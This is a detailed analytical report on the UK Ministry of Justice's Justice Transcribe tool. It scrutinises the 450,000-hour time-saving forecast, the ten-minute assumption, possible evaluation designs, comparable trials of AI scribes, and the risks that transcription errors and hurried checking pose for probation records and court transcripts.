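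### Why the Crown Court needs a stricter standard

The most demanding proposal is to use Justice Transcribe in the Crown Court, which tries serious criminal cases. On 14 April 2026, the Ministry announced a study, led by HMCTS, of whether the tool could transcribe hearings to the required accuracy, faster and more cheaply. The Ministry of Justice's *AI court transcripts to boost access to justice for victims* says that victims have paid hundreds or even thousands of pounds for the contractors' transcripts. From spring 2027, victims will be able to request the judge's sentencing remarks for free. New Law Journal's *AI transcripts put to the test* (2026) reports that Sir Brian Leveson had recommended research into AI transcripts in his review of the criminal courts.

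In March 2026 the courts minister, Sarah Sackman, told Parliament that the main reason for transcribing hearings was to make justice more open. She added that the department had not published an estimate of the time that AI transcription would save across the courts (Parallel Parliament, *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, 2026).

An officer writing a case note selects what matters and puts it in his or her own words, so a misheard word in the underlying transcript does no harm if the note has the meaning right. A court transcript, however, records the words themselves, and its readers, who may include appeal judges, often weren't in the courtroom and have no other account to check it against.

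Suppose a judge tells the jury, "You must not hold his silence against him." If the software drops "not", the transcript will contain a serious legal error that the judge never made, and the defendant may seek to appeal because of it. If the judge did leave out "not", speech recognition software that favours familiar phrases could add it, and the transcript would hide a genuine ground for appeal. This second mistake is worse because the sentence would look correct, whereas a careful reader might query a missing "not".

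Hearings are also long. At the speaking rate of the half-hour supervision meeting in the earlier example, five hours in court would produce about 40,000 words. Even the contractors' 99.5% standard would allow 200 errors in that transcript. Finding them by listening to the whole recording would take at least five hours, which would use up much of the saving. The HMCTS study therefore needs to measure correction time as well as the accuracy of the first draft. It should also separately count errors that change a name, a number or a negative.

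A court transcript has to record the wording accurately, as well as what happened and what people meant, which is all a probation case note has to get right.

The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, welcomed the study, with conditions. Its vice president, Brett Dixon, asked for the research to assess accuracy, fairness, confidentiality and staff training needs, New Law Journal reports. He also wanted audio recordings kept so that transcripts could be checked against them. In the example of the missing "not", a recording would quickly show whether the word was spoken. Without one, the parties would have to rely on their notes and memories of a sentence spoken months earlier, which the judge might have no reason to remember.

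Keeping the audio also creates risks. Katie Wheatley, a partner at the law firm Bindmans, said she would expect the research to cover how to verify accuracy and how to protect sensitive recordings, including those of closed proceedings, from which the court has excluded the public or even some of the parties. A court would need to control who can listen to such a recording and log each time someone does. It would also have to decide who can ask for a correction and how to notify people who already hold the faulty transcript. Sackman has said that decisions on expanding AI transcription in the courts will include "robust processes" for identifying, challenging and correcting errors.

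## How the 450,000 hours are calculated

The Ministry of Justice gave its June forecast of 450,000 hours only a few lines, at the end of a release of usage statistics. Probation Workforce Transformation (PWT), a team within HMPPS, produced the forecast from assumptions about adoption, the time saved per meeting and the number of meetings in a year. The Ministry has not published the formula, but it is hard to see how PWT could have combined these inputs except by multiplying them:

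Hours saved a year = meetings a year × share of meetings in which officers use the tool × minutes saved per meeting ÷ 60

The values PWT put into the model are also unpublished, and many combinations would produce 450,000 hours. One is 3.6 million meetings a year, with officers using the tool in 75% of them and saving ten minutes each time. Another is three million meetings, with the same 75% use and 12 minutes saved each time. An error in any one input changes the result in proportion. If officers used the tool in 60% of the 3.6 million meetings instead of 75%, the saving would fall by a fifth, to 360,000 hours.

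The Ministry calls the figure a "workload reduction expectation", which may explain why PWT needed one. In March 2026 the junior minister Jake Richards told Parliament that a reform programme would cut probation workloads by 25% by April 2027, and gave Justice Transcribe as an example of how better digital tools would help (Parallel Parliament). A modelled figure was reasonable because HMPPS has to estimate such savings in advance, and in June most officers had only had the tool for about three months. But planners who have to find a 25% reduction also have a reason to prefer generous assumptions.

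The same reforms could reduce the time the tool saves. Richards said that probation would prioritise supervision soon after release and focus on the people who pose the highest risk. If officers hold fewer meetings with everyone else, they will have fewer notes to write. HMPPS would then need to avoid counting the same time twice, once for removing a meeting and again for shortening its note.

Of the Ministry of Justice's three statistical releases, only June's contains the forecast. The February release did not mention it. The Ministry wrote in the introduction to its August release that a PWT forecast was included, but the release contains no forecast figure. The introduction repeats June's wording, so the discrepancy may be a drafting mistake and does not show that HMPPS has abandoned the estimate.

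### Whether the NAO checked the figure

Scottish Legal News attributes the 450,000 hours to a National Audit Office (NAO) case study but does not mention HMPPS's model or any check by the auditors. The NAO's web page for the case study does not give the figure. It is therefore unclear from these two sources whether the NAO credited the estimate to HMPPS or tested it.

Anyone relying on the figure can check the full case study for its source and a description of what the auditors did. If the auditors only checked that the number matches HMPPS's spreadsheet, they ruled out a copying error but did not learn whether officers save ten minutes on a note. Unless the case study describes a test of the assumptions, it is safest to describe the figure as an HMPPS forecast that the NAO repeated.

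The NAO wrote about Justice Transcribe again on the web page for its overview of the department, published on 3 December 2026. It said the Ministry had introduced the tool throughout the Probation Service to reduce the time staff spend writing up meetings, but the page gives no figure for the reduction.

### The running total of hours

The Ministry also publishes a running total of time saved, which is easy to confuse with the forecast. It calculates this total by multiplying the number of meetings staff have summarised with the tool since 7 October 2025 by ten minutes. The ten-minute figure also comes from PWT, which advised that the tool "may save around 10 minutes per meeting". In February the Ministry described this as a "broad operational assumption", and it used the same assumption in June and August.

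| Meetings counted up to | Meetings summarised | Hours at ten minutes each | Average meetings a week since the previous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February 2026 | Over 150,000 | 25,000 | 8,200 |
| 2 June 2026 | Over 800,000 | 133,333 | 41,400 |
| 29 July 2026 | Over 1.2 million | 200,000 | 49,100 |
| 14 September 2026 | Over 1.5 million | 250,000 | 44,700 |

The September count, the most recent, comes from the AI Action Plan Explorer, where the Ministry of Justice gives the number of meetings but no hours. The 250,000 hours in the table are that count multiplied by the same ten minutes per meeting. The weekly averages for the first row cover the period from 7 October.

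The hours in the table rose tenfold between February and September because the number of meetings did. They would have risen just as much if the tool had saved no time. The growth is good evidence that officers use Justice Transcribe, and it would be surprising if so many kept using a tool that slowed them down. But it cannot confirm that the tool saves ten minutes per meeting.

The meeting counts are much more reliable than the hours, because they come from the software's own logs and the Ministry checked its counting method before publishing them. However, the Ministry counts "recorded usage events" in which the tool generated a summary, and it does not say whether two summaries of one meeting count once or twice. An officer may also reject a summary and write the note by hand. That meeting would still add ten minutes to the running total of time saved, even though the officer lost time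 on it.

The Ministry of Justice's August release lists over 1.2 million meetings summarised and, separately, over 1.2 million meetings transcribed, with 200,000 hours under each. These are almost certainly the same meetings, because the tool makes a transcript before it drafts a summary. Adding the two figures would give 400,000 hours, which is close to the forecast but almost certainly counts the same hours twice.

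The caveats have also tended to disappear as people repeat the total. The Ministry wrote in each release that the hours were "an illustrative estimate only". It later told Parliament that 800,000 meetings represented around 130,000 hours saved, and still mentioned the ten-minute estimate, according to Solicitor News' *Justice transcribes data records over 1 million probation meetings, summarised*. But Solicitor News also says the Ministry separately reported over a million uses and more than 160,000 hours saved. A million meetings at ten minutes each come to about 167,000 hours, so the Ministry almost certainly did the same multiplication, but this time it presented the result as an achievement.

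### Whether officers use the tool enough

At ten minutes a meeting, officers would have to summarise 2.7 million meetings a year to save 450,000 hours:

450,000 hours × 60 ÷ 10 = 2.7 million meetings

The running total of 250,000 hours cannot be compared directly with this forecast. It covers a little more than 11 months, and most officers did not have the tool for the first four. The period after 2 June is a fairer test, because by then the Ministry had given the tool to every probation officer.

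Between 2 June and 14 September, the count rose by about 700,000 meetings in 104 days. Over a full year, that pace would produce about 2.46 million meetings:

700,000 ÷ 104 × 365 ≈ 2.46 million

With 12,000 users, the summer's pace is about 205 meetings per user a year. If each meeting saved ten minutes, the total would be roughly 410,000 hours, about 9% less than the forecast of 450,000, which would need 225 meetings per user. The assumed level of use therefore looks realistic.

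The apparent shortfall of 40,000 hours is small enough to be explained by rounding. The Ministry gives its counts as "over" a round number, so the true increase could have been larger or smaller than 700,000. If each count was up to 100,000 higher than the published figure, the increase was between 600,000 and 800,000 meetings, which gives 350,000 to 470,000 hours a year. The forecast of 450,000 falls within that range. Rounding could also explain the slower pace after 29 July, as could the August holidays, when officers and the people they supervise are away more often. A count covering the autumn would help to separate the two explanations.

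More seriously, the counts include all probation staff who use the tool, while the forecast covers only sentence management practitioners. The Ministry does not publish a breakdown by role. If other staff held a tenth of the meetings, the practitioners' share of the summer's use would come to about 370,000 hours a year instead of 410,000.

The caseload provides a rough check on the number of meetings. Across all 241,540 people, 2.7 million meetings a year would average about 11 each. If the meetings involved only the roughly two-thirds who are supervised in the community, the average would be nearly 17, or about one every three weeks.

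Monthly meetings are the usual minimum, and some people see their officer much more often, so these numbers are possible. But they count only the meetings in which an officer used the tool. Officers will reasonably choose not to record some conversations, so the total number of meetings must be higher. PWT must have assumed a figure for this total, and it should be among the easiest inputs to publish, because officers already log their appointments.

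### How much depends on the ten minutes

The time saved per meeting is much less certain than the number of meetings and affects the estimate more. The estimate would halve if each meeting saved five minutes instead of 10, and rise by half if each saved 15.

| Minutes saved per meeting | Hours a year at the summer's pace | Hours a year with 2.7 million meetings | Meetings a year needed to save 450,000 hours |
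|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 205,000 | 225,000 | 5.4 million |
| 10 | 409,000 | 450,000 | 2.7 million |
| 15 | 614,000 | 675,000 | 1.8 million |

At the summer's rate of use, one minute more or less per meeting changes the annual saving by about 41,000 hours. If officers saved 11 minutes a meeting, they would reach the forecast 450,000 hours without using the tool more often. Gaining the same number of hours through extra use would take nearly 250,000 more meetings a year. HMPPS would therefore learn more from timing a good sample of notes than from updating the meeting count again.

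PWT probably used the ten-minute assumption in the forecast, because the same team supplied both and the Ministry published them in the same document. But the Ministry does not say so, and PWT could have used different times for different kinds of meeting.

The reported reductions in note-writing time do not test the assumption of a ten-minute saving, because each can be made to agree with it by choosing a suitable length for the original note. Ten minutes is half of a 20-minute note, which fits the 50% reduction that the Ministry of Justice reported from the pilots. It is also 75% of a note that takes a little over 13 minutes, which fits the figure on the Ministry's pilot page. Richards told Parliament that the tool cuts writing-up time by "more than 70%", which fits a note that takes about 14 minutes. To allow a test, the Ministry would have to publish how long officers took to write notes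 before they had the tool.

One officer in the pilot said they would otherwise have spent a whole morning catching up on the notes from ten appointments. If the morning lasted three hours and all ten notes were still to write, each would have taken about 18 minutes. That makes a saving of ten minutes believable, although the evidence is one officer's description of an exceptionally busy day.

The Ministry acknowledges that its assumption does not account for differences in the length and type of meeting, how officers use the tool and the quality of the summaries. These differences would not affect the national total if ten minutes were the right average, but that average depends on the mix of meetings, which can change.

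Suppose that officers save 12 minutes on a full supervision meeting and three minutes on a short telephone call. If a third of the recorded conversations are calls, the average saving is nine minutes. If calls grow to half, the average falls to seven and a half minutes, and 2.7 million meetings would save about 338,000 hours instead of 405,000. The tool would still save as much time as before on each kind of meeting, and the usage figures might even rise.

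The average time saved may have changed as the tool spread. The first users probably included many who were keen to try it, and people tend to start with the tasks where a new tool helps most. PWT's ten-minute figure dates from February or earlier, when officers had summarised about a tenth of the meetings counted by September. Later users may save less because they type quickly or already write short notes. They could also save more if the early users were the better organised ones. The Ministry has used the same ten minutes throughout, so its figures cannot show whether the saving has changed.

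It is also unclear whether the ten minutes are a gross or a net saving. The gross saving is the writing time an officer avoids, and the net saving subtracts the time spent operating the tool and checking and correcting its draft. If ten minutes is the gross figure and those tasks take four minutes, the officer saves six minutes per meeting. The total for 2.7 million meetings would then be 270,000 hours instead of 450,000, even if officers used the tool just as often.

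### Turning hours into days

On 9 June, the day after the forecast came out, the government announced in *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* that Justice Transcribe could free up "the equivalent of 18,750 calendar days" every year. This is the same forecast divided by 24:

450,000 hours ÷ 24 = 18,750 days

The government's figure of 18,750 days counts calendar days of 24 hours, which are an odd unit for staff time. A full-time working day is about seven and a half hours, so 450,000 hours is about 60,000 working days. Using calendar days therefore makes the forecast sound smaller than it is. A manager who mistook the 18,750 days for working days and converted them back would get about 141,000 hours, less than a third of the original figure.

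In the same announcement, David Lammy spoke of "thousands of days of admin work saved" for probation staff. He used the past tense, so he was presumably referring to the running total. The 133,333 hours that the Ministry had published the day before come to about 5,600 days of 24 hours or 17,800 working days. The 17,800 figure is close to 18,750 only by coincidence, since it is an estimate in working days for the tool's first eight months, while 18,750 is a forecast in 24-hour days for a whole year.

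## How to test whether the time is really saved

HMPPS can replace the assumed ten minutes with a measured figure only by timing officers at work, and the result will depend on when the timing starts and stops. An officer's work on a recorded meeting begins with explaining the recording and setting up the device, and ends when the approved note is in nDelius. Timing only the typing would overstate the saving, because that is the part the tool takes over.

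### What to time

A sound test starts by measuring how long officers take to write notes before they get the tool. They could keep a diary for a fortnight, which is cheap but relies on them filling it in promptly when they are tired. An observer with a stopwatch is more accurate but costs more, and people work differently when watched. Software can log how long each note is open on screen and cover thousands of notes, but it misses work done on paper and may count time the officer spent on a phone call with the note still open.

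Once officers have the tool, the test has to repeat the same measurement and include the time they spend reading the draft, comparing it with the transcript and correcting it. Somebody also has to check a sample of the finished notes for errors, because otherwise the officers who approve their drafts without reading them will appear to save the most time.

The test should also time the notes of meetings that officers choose not to record. Suppose an officer records routine appointments but writes by hand after someone discloses abuse, when the note would be long anyway. Comparing her recorded and unrecorded meetings would count the difference between easy and hard notes as time saved by the tool. It is safer to compare the average note-writing time across all meetings of officers who have the tool, whether or not they used it, with the average for officers who don't have it. Statisticians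 call this an intention-to-treat analysis. It gives a smaller figure than counting recorded meetings alone, but managers need this figure because some meetings will be unsuitable for the tool even when officers have it.

Finally, the test has to count the time of people who never use the tool. A Senior Probation Officer may have longer notes to read, and someone has to deal with faults and answer questions.

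### Gross and net saving

The net saving is the writing time avoided (the gross saving) less the work the tool creates:

Net minutes per meeting = gross minutes saved − checking and correcting − operating the tool

For a team or a whole service, the calculation also has to include other people's work:

Net hours = (meetings with the tool × net minutes per meeting − extra minutes for other staff) ÷ 60

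Suppose an officer takes 16 minutes to write a note by hand. With the tool, she writes for four minutes, adding her own view of the risk and anything the microphone missed, so the gross saving is 12 minutes. She then spends six minutes checking and correcting the draft, and one minute explaining the recording and starting it. The net saving is five minutes.

She records 15 of her 20 meetings that week. This saves her three hours gross and 75 minutes net. If her manager spends an extra 15 minutes reading her longer notes, the service gains one hour.

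In this example, the officer's writing time fell by 75%, the same reduction that the Ministry reports on its pilot page, but the total time she spent on each recorded note fell by only 31%, from 16 minutes to 11. A reported reduction is therefore hard to interpret unless the organisation says which tasks it timed.

### Four designs, from weakest to strongest

Even a test that times all the right tasks can give the wrong answer, because something other than the tool may have changed how long officers spend on notes. The designs below differ mainly in how many of these other causes they can rule out.

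| Design | What it can rule out | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff estimate their own saving | That users see no benefit | Poor memory, enthusiasm, and silence from people who gave up on the tool |
| Timing the same officers before and after | Poor memory | Anything else that changed in the same period |
| Staggered rollout, with timing in early and late offices | Changes that affected every office equally | Differences between the offices that went first and those that waited |
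| Randomised trial | Existing differences between the groups, apart from chance | Officers behaving differently because they are in a trial, or the two groups influencing each other |

Before-and-after timing would have been particularly risky in probation, because three other digital services launched nationally in the same month as Justice Transcribe.

A staggered rollout deals with this by using the offices that are still waiting as a comparison. Suppose that the average note takes 16 minutes everywhere in January. By May it takes ten minutes in the offices with the tool and 14 in those without:

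Effect of the tool = (16 − 10) − (16 − 14) = 4 minutes

Comparing times before and after in the early offices alone would have put the tool's saving at six minutes, but two of those minutes came from something that affected every office. The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. That assumption is doubtful if the keenest managers volunteered to go first, and much safer if HMPPS chose the order by lot. Choosing by lot also makes a staggered rollout a form of randomised trial, so the last two rows of the table overlap.

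A randomised trial that timed only typing would give a precise estimate of the gross saving but leave out the time spent checking the output. A before-and-after study that covered the whole task might be more useful to a manager.

### Where Justice Transcribe stands

The Ministry of Justice has published usage counts, ratings and percentages for Justice Transcribe, but no evaluation that gives a method and a sample size. In its Action Plan Explorer, it writes that the tool "is delivering measurable impact", but the only measurements it gives there are the numbers of officers and meetings. Jake Richards told Parliament in October 2025 that early evaluations were positive, so internal ones presumably exist. The National Audit Office lists "evaluation methods" among the subjects of its case study, so the full case study is the first place to look for how the Ministry tested the tool.

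Most of the public evidence belongs in the weakest row of the table. Staff have said they spend less time on notes, and according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, practitioners also reported less stress and more confidence. The reports about stress should be taken seriously because officers know best how stressed they are. Without the method, a reader can't tell whether the pilot reductions of 50% and 75% come from before-and-after timing, which would put them one row higher, or from officers' guesses.

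The in-app ratings, which average 4.7 out of 5 across more than 63,000 reviews, look like the largest body of evidence. By 2 June 2026, when the Ministry of Justice counted them, users had summarised over 800,000 meetings. If each review concerned a different meeting, users rated about 8% of them. The other 92% could have been just as good, or users could have skipped the rating when a draft annoyed them and they wanted to get on with rewriting it. If the unrated meetings would have averaged 3.5, the true average would be about 3.6:

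0.08 × 4.7 + 0.92 × 3.5 ≈ 3.6

There is no evidence that the unrated meetings were that bad. But collecting more voluntary ratings would not show whether they were, because a larger sample reduces chance error without reducing the bias from who chose to reply. The number also counts reviews rather than people, so one enthusiastic officer may have left hundreds. A satisfied user has not necessarily saved time. An officer might give five stars because the tool lets her look at the person in front of her, even if checking the draft takes as long as writing the note did.

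Weak evidence is common for AI in the justice system. Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, a review for the Nuffield Foundation, mapped 45 tools in use or development in administrative, civil and family justice. Legal Futures' *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (2026) reports that only seven had any public evaluation data, and quotes the review's description of many performance claims as "self-reported and unverified". The review did not cover probation, although Sargeant expects its findings to apply to criminal justice too. She warns that organisations and suppliers risk optimism bias when they evaluate their own tools. She also found no evaluation of a UK deployment that examined whether human oversight works in practice. That gap affects estimates of time saved as well as safety, because the time needed for proper checking can't be measured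 until someone has established what it involves.

The Ministry is running a better test at the Office of the Public Guardian, which investigates suspected misuse of powers of attorney. The Ministry's Justice AI Unit is piloting software there that sorts financial transactions into categories. The pilot monitors accuracy and "time saved compared to manual methods", according to the Explorer. Probation notes are harder to time because meetings vary more than bank statements do, but the same comparison with manual work applies.

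### What trials with doctors found

Doctors, like probation officers, have to write up their conversations between appointments. Hospitals have bought "ambient scribes", which record a consultation and draft the clinical note, and researchers have tested some of them in randomised trials.

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two AI scribes or to neither. The trial ran for two months from November 2024 and covered 14 specialties. The researchers measured the time spent on each note from the electronic record system instead of asking the doctors. Doctors given a scribe called Nabla cut their time per note by 9.5% compared with the control group. Those given Microsoft's DAX Copilot cut theirs by 1.7%, which was too small to distinguish from no effect.

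Those percentages are far below the 50% and 75% from the probation pilots, but part of the gap comes from how often doctors used the scribes. They used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits, and the 9.5% is an average over all of them. If the scribe made no difference to the visits where doctors left it off, the saving in the others was roughly a third:

9.5% ÷ 29.5% ≈ 32%

This calculation is rough because doctors probably chose the visits where a scribe would help most. Even so, a third is well below what the Ministry reports and happens to be close to the 31% net saving in the probation officer example.

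Majid Afshar and colleagues (2025) staggered the introduction of an AI scribe in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Practitioner Well-Being*. They gave it to 66 clinicians at UW Health, in the American Midwest, over 24 weeks, randomising the order in which groups started. The clinicians reported less burnout and spent less time on notes. HMPPS could have used a similar design at little extra cost when it expanded Justice Transcribe from 1,000 officers to all of them, by drawing lots for the order in which offices joined.

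These trials make it more believable that Justice Transcribe saves officers some time, because the task is very similar. They also give reason to doubt that a large percentage saving from a pilot would be as large in a randomised comparison. Two scribes tested in the same hospitals during the same months produced different results, so a buyer can't assume that one product's saving applies to another.

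The size of the effect does not transfer to probation. A doctor's note may take only a few minutes, much of it from templates, while a probation officer may have to reconstruct a half-hour conversation about housing, drink and an ex-partner, so there is more typing to save but also more to check. The doctors were also new to their scribes, which ran on models from 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since. Apart from the extra checking, these differences suggest a larger saving in probation than in the trials.

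### Copilot in the civil service and AI notes in social work

The government's trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, show how much an estimate of time saved can depend on the method. The Government Digital Service gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants in the last three months of 2024. Its report, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), gave an average saving of 26 minutes a day, based on users' own estimates.

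The Department for Business and Trade studied the use of 1,000 Copilot licences over the same months. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot in the Department for Business and Trade* (2025) reported that most users were satisfied and that many saved time on written tasks, but it found no evidence that the savings had made the department more productive. On set tasks, Copilot users analysed data in Excel more slowly and less well than colleagues without it.

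Copilot is a general assistant, and summarising meetings is one of the things it does best, so its Excel result is not evidence about probation notes. But satisfied civil servants reported savings from Copilot that the department could not find in its output. The same gap between survey answers and observed results could exist for Justice Transcribe, because the published evidence on it consists largely of satisfied users reporting savings.

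Social work is the closest comparison with probation, since social workers also write notes about risk that courts may later read. But the evidence there is weaker than in medicine. For *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities that were using or trying out AI transcription. Many said the tools saved them time, and the interviewees differed widely in how thoroughly they checked the drafts. Interviews cannot establish an average saving, but the variation in checking matters for any test in probation. An officer who skims a draft will have a net saving far more than a minute or two larger than one who compares it line by line with the transcript, so the average will depend on how many of each the sample contains.

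Quick checking may also create work for other people. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reported a warning that social workers' use of these tools was "impacting the integrity of written documents", with significant risks for family justice. The warning is about quality, not time, but if a lawyer or judge has to sort out an unreliable document, the work has moved to them from the social worker.

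### Hertfordshire's witness statements

*Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026), a paper published by HM Inspectorate of Probation in July, describes work moving in this way when Hertfordshire police tried out a language model to write witness statements. Officers taking the statements had less paperwork, but the disclosure officer and the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) had more, because they had to disclose every version of a statement that officers had produced with the tool.

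Disclosure is the duty to give the defence any material that might weaken the prosecution's case or help the defendant. A disclosure officer goes through what the police hold and identifies what may qualify, and prosecutors review it. With a handwritten statement there may be only one version to consider. If the software drafts a statement and the officer corrects it twice, there are three versions, and a difference between them could matter at trial. A defence lawyer would want to know, for example, if the first draft said "black coat" and the final statement said "dark jacket".

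The evaluators found the extra work because they looked beyond the time officers spent taking statements. A study that timed only that step would have shown a clear success. According to *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026), the evaluators interviewed the tool's users and other people with a stake in the process. They also compared the quality of statements written by people and by the tool, but the two sets came from different interviews, so differences in quality could have come from the witnesses instead of the tool. Neither paper gives the hours saved or added, so it is unknown whether Hertfordshire gained or lost time overall.

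Probation case notes rarely go through criminal disclosure, so the same burden is unlikely to arise there. The nearest equivalent is probably answering requests from people on probation for copies of their records. If the Probation Service keeps transcripts and early drafts, the staff who answer these requests may have to read and redact the transcript of a half-hour meeting instead of a page of notes. Anyone testing Justice Transcribe should ask those staff whether their workload has grown.

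McClory-Tiarks and colleagues also warn that AI may increase the burden on its users, because they have to check its outputs carefully. They add that a tool may fail to save time in an overloaded service but succeed after the service has spent money on improvements such as updating its other systems. That is plausible in probation, where copying a finished note from one system to another could use up a minute or two of the time saved on each note.

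The staff accounts in the NAO's case study, as Scottish Legal News reports them, suggest instead that Justice Transcribe saves officers time. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues did not measure the tool and write only that checking "might" add work. The staff accounts are better evidence about officers' own time because they come from people who use the tool, and its heavy use supports them.

But officers cannot report work that has moved to people they never meet. The police officers in Hertfordshire, for example, could truthfully have said that the tool saved them time. Staff accounts therefore make it likely that the average officer saves time overall, but they don't show how much time is saved or how much of it the Probation Service keeps.

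### A test that HMPPS could still run

Every officer now has Justice Transcribe, so HMPPS can no longer compare officers who have the tool with officers still waiting for it. But if nDelius stores when officers saved each note, analysts could compare the first 1,000 officers to get the tool with everyone else between October 2025 and January 2026. This would show whether notes reached the file sooner, but not how long they took to write.

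To measure the minutes saved, HMPPS could ask a few hundred officers to work without the tool for a fortnight, choosing at random who does so first. Each officer would then supply notes written with and without it. Some would resent losing the tool, and those out of practice at taking notes might be slower than they used to be, which would exaggerate the saving. A short practice period would reduce that problem.

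A simpler version, with two separate groups, gives an idea of the numbers involved. Suppose the trial should be able to detect a difference of two minutes per note, which is worth 90,000 hours a year over 2.7 million meetings. Suppose also that note-writing times typically vary by about ten minutes around their average (a standard deviation of ten). The usual formula, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the standard 5% significance level, is:

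Notes per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² ÷ 2² ≈ 392

That assumes 392 unrelated notes, but notes by the same officer resemble each other because some people write quickly and others don't. If each officer times ten notes, and 30% of the variation comes from differences between officers, the number has to rise by a factor of 3.7:

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7

Each group then needs about 1,450 notes, or 145 officers, so the whole trial would involve 290 of the 12,000 users. If logging the times took one minute per note, the officers would spend about 48 hours on it in total. Somebody would also have to check a sample of the notes for errors and ask managers about their own workload, which would take longer than logging the times.

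A test would be easier in the courts pilot, because the tool is not yet standard there. The Ministry could randomly choose which interviews for pre-sentence reports practitioners record. It could then time each report from the start of the interview to its delivery to the court, including any corrections the defendant's lawyer requests.

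## Checking the notes and protecting the people recorded

A wrong case note can do harm months after the meeting, when people who weren't there rely on it. In the earlier invented example, Ryan told his officer that he couldn't go to the home of his ex-partner, Kelly, because his licence forbids it. The transcript had "can" instead of "can't", and according to the draft note he could visit her. The officer could approve that draft in a hurry if the next person is already in the waiting room.

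Six weeks later that officer is off sick, and a colleague reviews Ryan's risk assessment. She reads the note, concludes that he is ignoring the condition, raises his assessed risk to Kelly from medium to high and makes him report every week. Her reasoning is sound given the note, but the error is now in two documents, and anyone who checks the assessment against the note will find that they agree.

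Ryan then misses two appointments, and a neighbour reports seeing a man like him in Kelly's street. The colleague asks for a recall, citing the appointments, the sighting and his "admission" that he visits Kelly. The missed appointments alone might have led only to a warning, but with the admission they look like part of a pattern, and he goes back to prison. He can challenge the recall, but he has to do so from prison and dispute a record that an official made on the day. If he also faces a new charge, the same "admission" could reach a judge in a pre-sentence report, as evidence that he disregards conditions meant to protect a former partner.

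Most errors would not get this far, because a careful colleague would ask Ryan about Kelly before changing his assessment, and a manager deciding on a recall should want more than one line in a file. An omission can be worse. If Ryan had admitted going to Kelly's and the draft left it out, nobody would know to warn her.

Search software can also bring back an old error. According to McClory-Tiarks and colleagues, nDelius now has an AI search function that finds case notes by meaning, even when the wording differs. An officer new to Ryan's case could search for contact with ex-partners and find the false sentence in seconds, without the conversation it came from.

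### How to check a draft

The Ministry of Justice expects practitioners in the courts pilot to review their drafts, but doesn't explain how in its public tracker. A sensible check starts with the statements someone might later act on.

| Part of the draft | What to compare it with | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Threats, self-harm, children, contact with a victim | The transcript, and the recording if one word decides the meaning | Did he say "can" or "can't"? |
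| Absences, excuses and warnings | The transcript and the appointment record | Is his reason there, and did I give this warning? |
| Agreed actions | The officer's own list from the meeting | Which of us promised to do this? |
| Names, dates, addresses and drugs | The existing file | Is this the right person and the right day? |
| Statements about risk or attitude | The officer's own judgement | Would I defend this sentence in court? |

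As well as checking each line of the draft, the officer has to skim the transcript for anything important that the draft leaves out. At the next appointment, the officer can take a minute to read the main points back ("Last time you told me you can't go to Kelly's") so that the person on probation can correct any mistakes. The officer should add each correction as a new dated entry and leave the old one visible, because somebody may need to know what an earlier decision relied on.

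Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland has a stricter routine for its social workers, who use a commercial tool called Magic Notes. Stephen Morgan, who runs the service, described it at a webinar that the children's care centre CELCIS published as *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*. Staff must edit every note, take responsibility for it and copy it into the case system themselves, and their line managers also check its quality. The council gave 1,100 staff compulsory training but let them decide whether to use the tool, and about 300 use it regularly. Voluntary use gives up some of the possible time saving, but it means nobody has to vouch for drafts from software they don't trust.

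Staff can satisfy a rule that they must edit every note by making a trivial change, such as moving a comma. The managers' check is more useful, provided they compare some notes with the transcript. A manager who reads only the finished note can tell whether it is clear and looks complete, but may miss an invented sentence because it reads well.

### Why checking gets weaker

People tend to trust automated systems too much and to assume that the output is more accurate or objective than their own judgement, which psychologists call automation bias. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues warn that high workloads could make it worse in probation. They are mainly concerned with software that recommends decisions, such as risk scores, but staff can also trust a draft note too much.

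An officer who has corrected a name in one draft and found no errors in the next 40 will reasonably read the following one more quickly. When several people are waiting, skipping the check saves several minutes immediately, while any harm from a missed error comes later and usually falls on somebody else. The officer may never find out, and so may come to believe that quick checks are safe.

This means that a more accurate tool can leave more errors in the files:

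Serious errors filed = notes × share of drafts with a serious error × share of those errors that officers miss

The time forecast seems to require 2.7 million notes a year. If 2% of drafts contained a serious error and officers missed a fifth of them, 10,800 seriously wrong notes would go on file each year. If a better model halved the error rate to 1%, but officers relaxed and missed half of the errors, the number would rise to 13,500. These percentages are invented, since nobody has published the real ones. HMPPS needs to measure both the tool's error rate and the officers' miss rate to know whether an update has made the records safer.

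Napo, the probation workers' union, passed a motion of no confidence in HMPPS's leadership and warned that excessive workloads, understaffing and burnout posed a "direct risk to the public", The Justice Gap reports. Napo does not appear to have taken a public position on Justice Transcribe. Its complaint is still relevant to the tool's main safeguard, because officers too busy to manage risk properly are also likely to be too busy to compare a draft with its transcript.

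HMPPS could measure the miss rate in training by giving officers a recorded mock meeting and a draft with planted errors, then counting how many they miss. It could also use the software's logs to check how long officers spend on a draft before approving it. At a normal reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 600-word draft takes two and a half minutes to read, so an officer who approves it after ten seconds has not read it. But if managers used these times to discipline people, officers would leave the draft open without reading it. The times would be more useful for finding offices where everyone is rushing.

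### What social workers reported

The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews for *Scribe and prejudice?* also provide some of the most relevant British evidence on errors. The interviews took place in England and Scotland from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a legal advice organisation for adult social care. They included social workers and managers, and covered adult and children's services.

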